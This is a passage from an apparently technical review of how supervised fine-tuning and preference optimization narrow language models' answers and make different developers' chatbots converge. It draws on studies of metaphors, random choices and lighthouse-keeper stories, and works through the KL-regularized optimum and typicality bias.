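In Liu's test, SFT reduced the number of groups, and later stages recovered most of the loss. The entropy Parikh measured hardly changed after SFT. Fortier and colleagues found that cosine similarity rose sharply at DPO, which means less variety. Depending on which result they cite, someone could therefore use Tülu to argue that DPO narrows answers or that it barely affects their variety. Liu's test doesn't isolate DPO, because the finished model had also been through RLVR, which may have contributed to the recovery.

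### Where the four studies agree

The results of all four studies are consistent with variety starting to fall before preference optimization. Three of the studies compared base models with later stages, and they found less variety after SFT in every line of training that used SFT. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of stages, but the OLMo models' answers were already very similar after SFT. A developer who skipped preference optimization would probably still get a model that repeats itself more than its base model does.

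The effect of DPO is much less consistent. It removed variety from Instruct and Zephyr, removed little from Think, and had opposite effects on Tülu depending on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues found that it slightly increased variety on a few tasks. These results don't support a general claim that DPO causes the narrowing, or that it doesn't.

After SFT and DPO, reinforcement learning changed average variety only slightly in the three studies that measured it separately. This may not hold for commercial chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the final training stage for the open models in these studies was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

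These results don't show that SFT makes different developers' models agree. Only Parikh compared the checkpoints with other developers' models. All three of his complete sequences of checkpoints come from the Allen Institute, which had already included SFT data from Tülu 3 in OLMo 3's base training.

A direct test would calculate the normalized overlap between OLMo's and Tülu's answers after each stage. Parikh has already sampled both models and published the transcripts, so this should take little new work. If SFT teaches the two models the same preferences, the normalized overlap should rise at that stage, whereas raw agreement could rise just because each model repeats itself more.

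## How preference optimization concentrates answers

The checkpoints show no consistent effect of DPO on the variety of answers. Theory is more definite, because the usual training objective has an exact optimal solution. That solution shows how a slight advantage for "oak" could grow until a model almost always answers "oak", and when two developers' models would give the same tree.

### The best solution to the objective

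In RLHF, the reward r(y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y. A model trained only to raise its reward can stop writing coherently, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, meaning the model before this stage. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some request, and q(y) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

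J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The sum is the average reward, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q\*(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. When we put this into the objective, p cancels and leaves

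J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q\*. The best tuned model is therefore q\*, the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. DPO uses no separate reward model, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that it fits a model of the same form.

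For any two answers y and z, the formula gives

q\*(y)/q\*(z) = p(y)/p(z) × exp([r(y) − r(z)]/β)

If "oak" and "maple" earn the same reward, preference optimization leaves their relative odds unchanged at any value of β. If "oak" earns 0.1 more, its odds over "maple" are multiplied by about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

### Why the best solution often has a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to check whether the best solution is varied, meaning that it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. With a weak penalty, it usually isn't. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds over its rival by more than 10⁴³. Even with equal rewards, the solution isn't varied if the starting model strongly prefers one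 good answer, because the tuned model keeps that preference.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. Both conclusions are correct, but a user will never see an answer with odds of one in 10⁴³.

A less likely answer can overtake a more likely one if its reward lead is larger than β times the logarithm of the starting odds against it. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1.0 but was about 6.7 times less likely at the start. By this formula, the two would tie at β ≈ 0.13. Consistent with that, the initially likelier answer led at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward answer led at β = 0.10.

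Actual training can concentrate answers more than the formula requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to reply with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. The best solution keeps the two numbers in their starting proportions. However, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a single number, usually 1, which the starting model gave more often. Unless the starting model almost never replied with 2, the training process itself must have removed some of the variety.

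*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the best solution exactly. With a small β, training may then drift towards repeating a few correct answers, because doing so also earns a high reward and is easier to reach.

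Training can also concentrate answers much less than the formula suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model and a common reinforcement learning method. Diversity of meaning fell only from 0.220 to 0.193, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96, well within the margin of error. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage had no penalty, according to Karouzos and colleagues, yet it changed average diversity only slightly. The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, so it can't be used to work out how far a particular chatbot has moved.

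Two models that each have a single peak may still give different answers, because when β is very small, a slight difference between their reward models could put the peaks on different trees.

### Typicality bias

If raters tend to prefer familiar text, preference optimization favours the answers that the starting model was already most likely to give. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. They link it to psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily read text to be truer and better. The paper is known mainly for a prompting remedy, but it also works out how the bias would affect a tuned model.

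They write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u(y) is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. The probability p(y) comes from a base model and stands in for how typical the text is. If training also starts from that base model, the best solution becomes

q\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it drops out. The tuned model then raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β). If α is three times β, the power is 4 and the temperature is 0.25. A reward model that matched the raters' judgments perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because the bias is in those judgments.

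To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and measured how likely each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a logistic regression that used the difference in log-likelihood to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer's lead in log-likelihood grew by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

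In four other preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of these datasets, so the pattern may not be limited to human raters.

This is good evidence that raters prefer text to which base models assign high probability, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it is typical. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. α would then partly measure quality. The four additional datasets didn't even allow controlling for correctness.

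We also can't tell from the estimates how strong the sharpening is. Zhang and colleagues used the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.57/L on the total. At β = 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but 1.06 for a 100-token answer. Raters might also have a different α for one-word answers, since HelpSteer's ratings are of ordinary chatbot replies.

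### When sharpening makes models agree

Suppose four answers are equally good. One base model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and another developer's base model gives them 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The first answer is the most likely in both models. If each model samples one answer, the two answers match 28% of the time.

If preference optimization raises each model's probabilities to the power 4, the first model becomes (0.72, 0.23, 0.05, 0.003) and the second becomes (0.64, 0.17, 0.17, 0.02). Their answers now match 51% of the time. Normalized overlap, which corrects for how much each model repeats itself, stays at 0.98. The models already had nearly the same preferences, and they match more often only because sharpening makes each model give its preferred answers more often.

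If we swap the second model's first two probabilities, it prefers the second answer. Before sharpening, the models still match 27% of the time, so a user could hardly tell the difference. The table compares the two cases at several powers.

| Power | Match, same favourite | Normalized overlap, same favourite | Match, different favourites | Normalized overlap, different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
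| 1 (no sharpening) | 28% | 0.98 | 27% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 51% | 0.98 | 28% | 0.53 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.00 | 13% | 0.17 |

In the second case, where the models' favourites differ, each model repeats itself just as much as in the first. But the same sharpening that nearly doubled agreement in the first case raises it by only one percentage point at power 4 and reduces it at higher powers. Sharpening makes models converge only where the base models' rankings already agree, especially about the top answer. On this view, the models could answer "oak" almost unanimously only if their base models already ranked it first, though perhaps by a small margin.

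### Shared rewards

Models can also converge because developers reward the same answers. In the earlier case with different favourites, both developers' rewards might favour the third answer enough to multiply its odds by 20. At β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.3 would do this. The first model would then give the third answer 83% of the time and the second would give it 87% of the time. Their answers would match 73% of the time, up from 27%, mostly on the third answer, which neither base model preferred.

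Typicality bias may work partly this way. Raters don't see a base model's probabilities, so they judge what is familiar from their own reading. If two developers hire similar raters, both models are pulled towards the same idea of typical text. Suppose the raters' idea matches the first model's base probabilities and α is three times β. Training then multiplies the second model's probabilities by the cube of the first model's base probabilities. The second model's favourite changes to the first answer, and the match rises from 27% to 50%. When each model's own probabilities were sharpened by the same power, the models kept their different favourites and the match was only 28%.

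A shared reward can favour one answer even when raters have different favourites. Skobelev and colleagues note that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose 40% of raters rank a political joke first, the atoms joke second and a dark joke last, while another 40% rank them in the opposite order. The remaining 20% like the atoms joke best and split evenly on the other two. The atoms joke wins the count, although only 20% of raters rank it first.

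The atoms joke then beats each rival in 60% of comparisons, though only a fifth of raters like it best. In the standard model of preferences used for RLHF, the log-odds of winning a comparison equal the difference in reward, so the atoms joke's reward is higher than each rival's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies its odds against each rival by 58. A model that initially told the three jokes equally often would end up telling the atoms joke 97% of the time. Raters' preference for an inoffensive joke, which forum commenters suggested as a cause, could produce near-unanimity in this way.

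Developers' instructions may make raters' judgments more alike. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose raters received guidance to focus on the substance of answers. When a language model sorted the raters' written reasons, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style. The paper presents this as a sign that the guidance worked. But people may not know why they prefer an answer, and raters are unlikely to write that they chose one because it seemed familiar.

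Raters still often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that many disagreements reflect personal taste, including in writing style. It also notes that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples on which raters disagreed most. If other developers filter their data the same way, reward models will learn mostly from judgments on which raters agree.

Model judges could make rewards even more similar, because several developers can use the same judge. Karouzos and colleagues report that the preference data for OLMo 3's Instruct version include pairs judged by a GPT model. But Phi-4 was trained on GPT-4o's judgments and still gives unusual answers, so using a popular judge isn't enough to produce the answers most models favour.

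### How to tell the two routes apart

If sharpening causes the agreement, each tuned model's top answer should be the one its own starting model ranked first, whereas shared rewards should move models with different top answers to the same one. Sharpening could therefore explain agreement in the 56% to 68% of categories where Parikh's base models ranked the common answer first, but not in the rest, where rewards or SFT must have changed the ranking.

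A more precise test follows from the formula for the best solution, which for any two answers gives

log[q\*(y)/q\*(z)] = (1 + α/β) · log[p(y)/p(z)] + [u(y) − u(z)]/β

Researchers could measure the probabilities that checkpoints from just before and just after preference optimization give to the same list of valid answers. They would plot the log-odds after training against those before and fit a straight line. A slope above 1 means that training sharpened the distribution. Answers far from the line gained or lost probability for other reasons. If the same answers gained in this way in models from different developers, the developers probably rewarded the same things.

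To isolate how preference optimization affects the similarity of models' answers, researchers must compare checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage. If they used base models as the "before" checkpoints, similarities caused by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same teacher model's answers would look like the effect of shared rewards.

Researchers could also take two starting models whose most likely answers differ and train both on the same preference data. If training only sharpens each model's distribution, making its most likely answer more likely, the two models would still differ, while a strong enough shared reward would lead both to the same answer. Training each model on preference data from a different group of raters would then show whether the agreement depends on sharing raters.

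### One pattern from a controlled pretraining mix

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, traced amplified patterns to their source by pretraining small models from scratch on public data. Besides mathematical documents and code, most of their mixes included two or three synthetic sets of mathematics problems with solutions in recognisable formats:

| Dataset | Format of solutions | Model that wrote them |
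|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | Code | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | Code, in a different style | Mixtral 8x7B |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | Ordinary language | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct |

They then skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three sets, at first used a mixture of formats, but within one pass through the problems it was writing almost everything in TinyGSM's format. Accuracy rose most during this change, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts later fell slightly. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some solutions in ordinary language.

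The formats came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning made one of them dominant, which supports the amplification account. But the format that became dominant wasn't always the one the model already used most. One model started with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant during reinforcement learning. Sharpening can't explain this change because it would have kept the formats in the same order.

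The reward for correct answers explains part of the change, because the winning format was usually the more accurate one, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. With a small β, the best solution keeps the correct answers to a problem in their starting proportions, so a format's final share should be roughly proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. TinyGSM's format would need to be more than 2.2 times as accurate as the other to take the lead, and the other would disappear only if it were almost never correct. As in the experiment with 1 and 2, training seems to have concentrated the answers more than the objective required.

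Small differences between models also changed which format took over. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with similar shares of each format, and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate. Yet OpenMathInstruct1's format took over, and the model ended up less accurate than the one trained on the original mix. Model size mattered too. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same three sets as the first small model, ended up using ordinary language most often, although that had been its least common format.

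These last two results show that amplification does not always make models agree. The small and large models had the same pretraining data and the same kind of reward, but reinforcement learning drove them towards different formats. Chatbots from different companies differ in both size and data, so their agreement on "oak" requires either that it was already the most likely answer in each model despite those differences, or that their rewards favour the same answer. The comparison is limited because the models were far smaller than commercial chatbots and the reward was for correct mathematics rather than human preference. Zhao and colleagues tracked solution formats, which may vary more across models than a favourite tree or joke.

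## Whether fine-tuning reveals shared preferences or creates them

If post-training only sharpens existing preferences, models can agree on "oak" only when their base models already favour it. Fortier and colleagues tested whether base models have such preferences, using metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it.

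The argument for the amplification account needs three premises:

1. A base model already prefers certain answers to open questions.
2. Base models from different developers prefer the same answers.
3. Fine-tuning makes a model give its preferred answers more often, but rarely replaces them.

If base models from different developers had different favourites, the argument would explain only why each model repeats itself.

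### Teaching the format without the answers

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset with no requests for metaphors, and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". The 30 metaphors covered topics other than the five being tested and left out any image that might influence the model's answers on those five. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of the five topics.

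The model tended to call time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. When the researchers taught it a less common format, "Like [image], [topic] is", it used similar images but repeated them less.

The model can't have copied these metaphors from the fine-tuning data, so it must have learned the associations earlier. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a similar effect for instruction following. Base models fine-tuned on one narrow task, such as writing poems from titles, also began to follow other kinds of instructions.

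However, the 30 examples taught a style as well as a format. Claude wrote them after the researchers asked it for creative, non-generic metaphors. A model that learns that style may choose different images from one that learns only to put an image after "is a".

### Prompting base models

A prompt can bring out a model's favourite without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues also had three base models continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama's answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, all three models gave more similar answers. The table shows each model's most common image with this longer prompt.

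| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

These results are good evidence that base models have favourites, at least for time, but weaker evidence that the favourites come from human writing. The prompt "Sure! Happy to help." is how a chatbot might begin a reply, and OLMo 3's base training included chatbot-style examples, so the prompt may bring out what the model learned from chatbot text. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have seen more instruction-like text in pretraining. An older base model such as davinci-002 would make a cleaner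 test.

Another prompt started with three example metaphors: life is a journey, love is a battlefield and anger is a fire. All three are clichés, so a model that continues the pattern should produce another cliché. To test how much the examples mattered, the researchers replaced them and again asked for metaphors about time.

| Images in the three examples | River | Thief | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
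| Rollercoaster, drug, storm (all common) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Journey, garden, microwave (mixed) | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Library, garden, kettle (less common) | 27% | 2% | 71% |

The river was still the most common image when the prompt gave less common examples, so clichés in the prompt don't fully explain its frequency, but its share fell by two thirds. In a separate test, examples about nature moved the models towards images such as mist, seeds and fog. A base model's preference can therefore look strong or weak depending on the prompt, and no single prompt shows how much of a chatbot's repetition existed before post-training.

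### Do different base models have the same favourites?

The first table compares three pairs of models on five topics, and the two models in a pair share a favourite in seven of the 15 comparisons. All three models prefer a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, but no two agree on nostalgia or hope. Fortier and colleagues note that the images for hope are related, since a light, a candle and a lighthouse all give light.

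Even models with the same favourite may not often give the same answer. If OLMo and Qwen each gave one answer, both would compare time to a thief 65% of the time (0.85 × 0.76). In the other six cases, both models would give the shared favourite between 9% and 24% of the time. Matches on other images would add to these figures.

When two models have different favourite answers, strong preferences limit how often they can agree. Llama compares time to a river in 87% of its answers, and OLMo compares it to a thief in 85%. Even if all of Llama's other answers used a thief and all of OLMo's used a river, the two models would match only 24% of the time. By comparison, two answers from Llama would both use a river 76% of the time.

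Chatbots usually compare time to a river, not a thief. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor about time from OLMo 3 7B after each of the three stages of post-training, and all three use a river. If that small sample is typical, OLMo's most common metaphor changed from a thief to a river between the prompted base model and the model after SFT, whereas sharpening alone would have made the thief more common.

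The difference in prompts might explain the change. The tuned model was asked to write a metaphor, whereas the base model was given the beginning of a sentence. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the tuned model the same unfinished sentence.

Parikh's ranking test covers many more questions, with 96 categories and about six popular answers in each. Base models already ranked the chatbots' top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

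This is the best evidence here that the preferences of base models resemble those of other developers' chatbots. The result is far above chance across 96 categories, so it is less likely to be a special case than the result for metaphors about five topics. However, the test compares only answers that chatbots often give. A base model could rank "oak" above the other trees on the list and still be more likely to name a tree that isn't on it.

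The percentages also don't show how often two base models have the same favourite. Suppose two models each rank the chatbots' top answer first in 56% of categories. They could both do so in anywhere from 12% to 56% of categories. If their results were independent, the overlap would be about 31%. It is probably higher, because some categories have more obvious favourites than others.

SFT did not raise the percentage, which for OLMo 3.1 32B was 68% both before and after. This is consistent with SFT leaving the ranking unchanged, but the total could also stay the same if changes in individual categories cancelled out. For example, SFT might have put the chatbots' favourite first in ten new categories and removed it from first place in ten others. Parikh has published his transcripts and code, so other researchers could compare the rankings category by category.

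His results are less clear about whether SFT sharpens the ranking, because he reports a rise in the top answer's probability only for this model. Fine-tuning doesn't always sharpen much. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own correct solutions to mathematics problems and found only a mild shift towards one solution format. They had removed duplicate solutions, so the training data no longer reflected how often the model had used each one. They also restarted from the original base model in each round, and they think this is why the shift was small.

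### Can fine-tuning add a new favourite?

To test whether fine-tuning can replace a favourite, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to Llama's training data, paired with the exact request they would use afterwards. Across four separate runs, the added metaphors used the model's most common image for the topic, its second most common, its sixth most common, or an implausible image involving food, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake.

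Fine-tuning increased the use of an image more when that image was already common. After fine-tuning on one example with the most common image, the model used that image in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. After one example with the sixth most common image, it used that image in 1% to 12% of its answers. None of the food images became common. The model fine-tuned on the sandwich example still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

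These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The researchers repeated two of the conditions with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the original parameters, to check whether LoRA had made new images harder to learn. The table shows how often the model used its favourite image.

| Topic and favourite image | No example of the topic | One example with the favourite | One example with food |
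|---|---|---|---|
| Time, river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia, photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt, shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language, map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope, seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The model never used the food images, but the examples still had an effect. The favourite's share fell on all five topics (last column), including from 79% to 32% for nostalgia. The four-point falls could be due to chance, but the larger falls for time and nostalgia probably aren't. Perhaps the model learned from the unusual examples to choose less conventional images without learning the images themselves. If so, fine-tuning can weaken a model's preference for its favourite image even when it doesn't replace that favourite.

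A model could also learn as much from a food example as from the river example and still appear to have learned only from the river. One example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, which multiplied its odds by about 6.8. Suppose one example multiplies the odds of any image by the same amount, and the model initially had a one in 100,000 chance of calling time a sandwich. One example would raise that chance to about one in 15,000, so the sandwich would almost certainly not appear in 100 answers.

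If each additional copy of the example also multiplied the odds by 6.8, the sandwich would reach about even odds after six copies. Fortier and colleagues found that the model learned the implausible metaphor about time after five to seven copies. The starting chance of one in 100,000 is invented, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the results can be explained without assuming that fine-tuning treats familiar and unfamiliar images differently.

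They show that SFT can introduce a new favourite, contrary to the paper's broader conclusion. The researchers reply that even one example is a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data. This argument is reasonable for metaphors for time if developers' datasets contain few of them, but it is less convincing for requests that appear often, such as those for jokes.

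It's also hard to compare these numbers with commercial training. The dataset had fewer than 1,000 examples, and the researchers trained the model on each one 14 times before testing it. One example in 985 is the same share as about 2,200 of the 2.2 million examples in OLMo 3 Instruct's SFT data. A developer is unlikely to include thousands of copies of one odd metaphor. But a teacher model with a strong preference could produce thousands of different examples that reflect it, and Fortier and colleagues did not test this.

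Other experiments show that a model can pick up an unlikely word very quickly. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, added one short text at a time to the instruction tuning or further pretraining of several models. They used 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 words, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". After learning a text that associated joy with vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water "can also be vermilion".

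Sun and colleagues measured this spread by dividing the word's probability after training by its probability before, in sentences on the same theme. The word spread more the less likely it had originally been in its own text, and very little if that probability was above about one in 1,000. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after training on a text only three times.

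This seems to contradict the metaphor experiment, in which familiar images gained the most, because the two studies measure change differently. A word that goes from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 becomes 100 times as likely, but few users would see it. The river rose from 57% to 90%, which made it only 1.6 times as likely, but users would easily notice the change. Both studies are consistent with fine-tuning making unfamiliar answers many times more likely while leaving them rare. Repetition, or a teacher that keeps giving the same answer, could then make them common.

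### Choosing among several rankings

In the amplification account, a base model has one ranking of answers, which post-training sharpens. But the prompting results suggest that a base model has many rankings, and that the text before the answer determines which one it uses. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) examines how fine-tuning affects these rankings.

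They used 15 tasks with a fixed list of valid answers, such as rolling a die or choosing a random digit. For each task, they wrote 100 openings for the model's reply, such as "According to my calculations, the number is" and "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is". They collected 2,000 valid answers after each opening, from the base model and from every stage of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. One opening might lead to a preference for 7 and another to a preference for 1. After SFT, the model's answers followed nearly the same distribution whatever the opening. That distribution was close to one the base model had already produced after one of the 100 openings. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed, by analogy with the small crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

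Later training mostly concentrated probability on the same answers. The researchers took the answers that made up 90% of the seed's probability and measured how much probability they received at each stage. By the end of post-training, these answers received about 1.43 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. For random numbers from 1 to 500, probability did not concentrate on the seed's main answers.

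The seed is weaker evidence than the analogy suggests. The researchers chose it by searching 100 base distributions for the one closest to the tuned model's answers. Some resemblance is likely with so many candidates, even if SFT created the new distribution independently. Their main measure was

(greatest distance from the seed to a tuned distribution) / (greatest distance from the seed to a base distribution)

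A low value was meant to show that SFT had converged on the seed, but it can also occur when the tuned distributions are all alike and at least one base distribution is far from them. A useful check would be to search the same 100 distributions for the closest match to an invented set of preferences. If that match were nearly as close as the seed's match to the tuned distributions, finding a seed would be weak evidence that SFT had converged on it.

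Samanta and colleagues also found that a distribution from OLMo 2's base model could serve as the seed for a model from another family, Tülu 3, whose base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that base models from two developers can produce similar distributions after suitable openings. The researchers describe the seed as a prediction of Tülu's behaviour, but they used Tülu's answers after SFT to find it. A real prediction would require identifying the seed before seeing those answers. The Allen Institute also post-trained both models, so similar tuning could explain why both settled on similar distributions.

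The researchers could not find a seed for random colour names or one-word metaphors about time, the two tasks closest to ordinary open questions. They instead used the average distribution after SFT, and found that later training concentrated probability on that distribution's main answers. Because this comparison starts after SFT, it does not show whether the preferences came from the base model.

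This study is also not fully independent of the metaphor experiments. Peter West co-wrote both papers, and both rely on Llama 3.1 8B. Parikh's test of Tülu 3 starts from the same base model.

Even so, the idea of choosing among rankings helps explain why favourites sometimes change. With the chatbot-style prompt, Llama's base model preferred a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After fine-tuning on the format alone, it preferred a photograph for nostalgia, a map for language and a compass for hope (or a seed, with full fine-tuning). Only two favourites, the river and the shadow, stayed the same. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may hold several sets of associations, and that different prompts or fine-tuning data bring out different ones.

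Suppose a base model continues a request for a metaphor with either a list of sayings or a reflective essay.

| | Thief | River |
|---|---|---|
| In a list of sayings | 60% | 20% |
| In a reflective essay | 5% | 90% |
| Base model, which writes the list 70% of the time | 44% | 41% |
| Tuned model, which writes the essay 90% of the time | 11% | 83% |

Fine-tuning changed the model's most common image from a thief to a river by making it write essays more often, and the river was already the more common image in essays. It taught the model nothing new about either image. If fine-tuning had only made the base model's most common answers even more common, the thief would have remained the most common image.

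This possibility doesn't fit neatly into any of the three accounts. The association between essays and rivers comes from pretraining, so models would need similar pretraining data to agree on the river, but they would also need post-training that teaches them the same style. If one developer trained its model to write essays and another trained its model to list sayings, the two models would prefer different images even if their base models were identical. To the extent that all developers teach the same helpful, polished style, post-training would be a shared cause of the agreement and would also amplify it.

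### From one model to several developers

The fine-tuning experiments by Fortier and colleagues show how a model comes to repeat an image, but they all used one base model, so they can't show directly why models from different developers agree. Only the prompting experiment compared base models from different developers, and those models agreed on some topics but not others. The researchers also chose metaphors because earlier work had found them especially repetitive. They report similar patterns for a few other tasks, such as naming a sorting algorithm, but their detailed results cover only the five topics.

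Similar pretraining data may not be enough to give models the same favourite, either. Zhao and colleagues trained small and large models, and the two sizes favoured different solution formats.

For a stronger test, researchers would fine-tune base models from several developers on two small datasets. Both would teach the same metaphor format and leave out the topics to be tested, but one would contain plain, familiar metaphors and the other unusual ones. People would write both datasets so that no chatbot's style could influence the results. Researchers would then calculate the normalized overlap between every pair of models, which corrects for how much each model repeats itself.

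If the base models share one ranking of answers and fine-tuning only sharpens it, models from different developers should prefer the same answers whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. If fine-tuning selects one of several rankings, models from different developers should agree more when they were fine-tuned on the same dataset. If each base model has its own preferences, agreement between developers should stay low even when each model gives the same answer every time.

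## Shared answers that web text does not explain

Some answers that chatbots share are rare in human writing, so web text does not easily explain why chatbots favour them. These cases are the main evidence that the similarity comes from post-training, and the best documented is a story about a lighthouse keeper.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five prompts asking for a story, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of OLMo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The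 Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Even if one model used a lighthouse in every story, it could supply at most a quarter of the total, so at least two others must also have used lighthouses. By the earlier formula for pooled answers, two stories from different models both mention a lighthouse at least 18% of the time. Among 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum, only 0.09% mention one, so both stories in a random pair would mention one about once in a million pairs. The forum's prompts usually supply a premise, which leaves writers less freedom to choose a setting, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

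### Rates in novels, web text and post-training data

Hamilton and Mimno looked for a source by comparing the generated stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with OLMo 3's training data. They used a classifier to find the fiction in that data, including 78,958 stories from post-training. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's stories | All four models' stories |
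|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |

"Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in novelists' writing, and 46 times as often as in the post-training fiction. Hamilton and Mimno chose words that were common in the generated stories, so some gap was inevitable, but not one this large.

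The figures for web fiction are probably too low, because the sample includes some non-fiction. In a test with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, a quarter of the passages that the classifier labelled as fiction were non-fiction. Fiction makes up much less than half of the web, so more than a quarter of the web sample may be non-fiction. But even if the true rates were ten times higher, the three names and the words "lighthouse" and "keeper" would still be far more common in the generated stories.

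### Different names, same lighthouse

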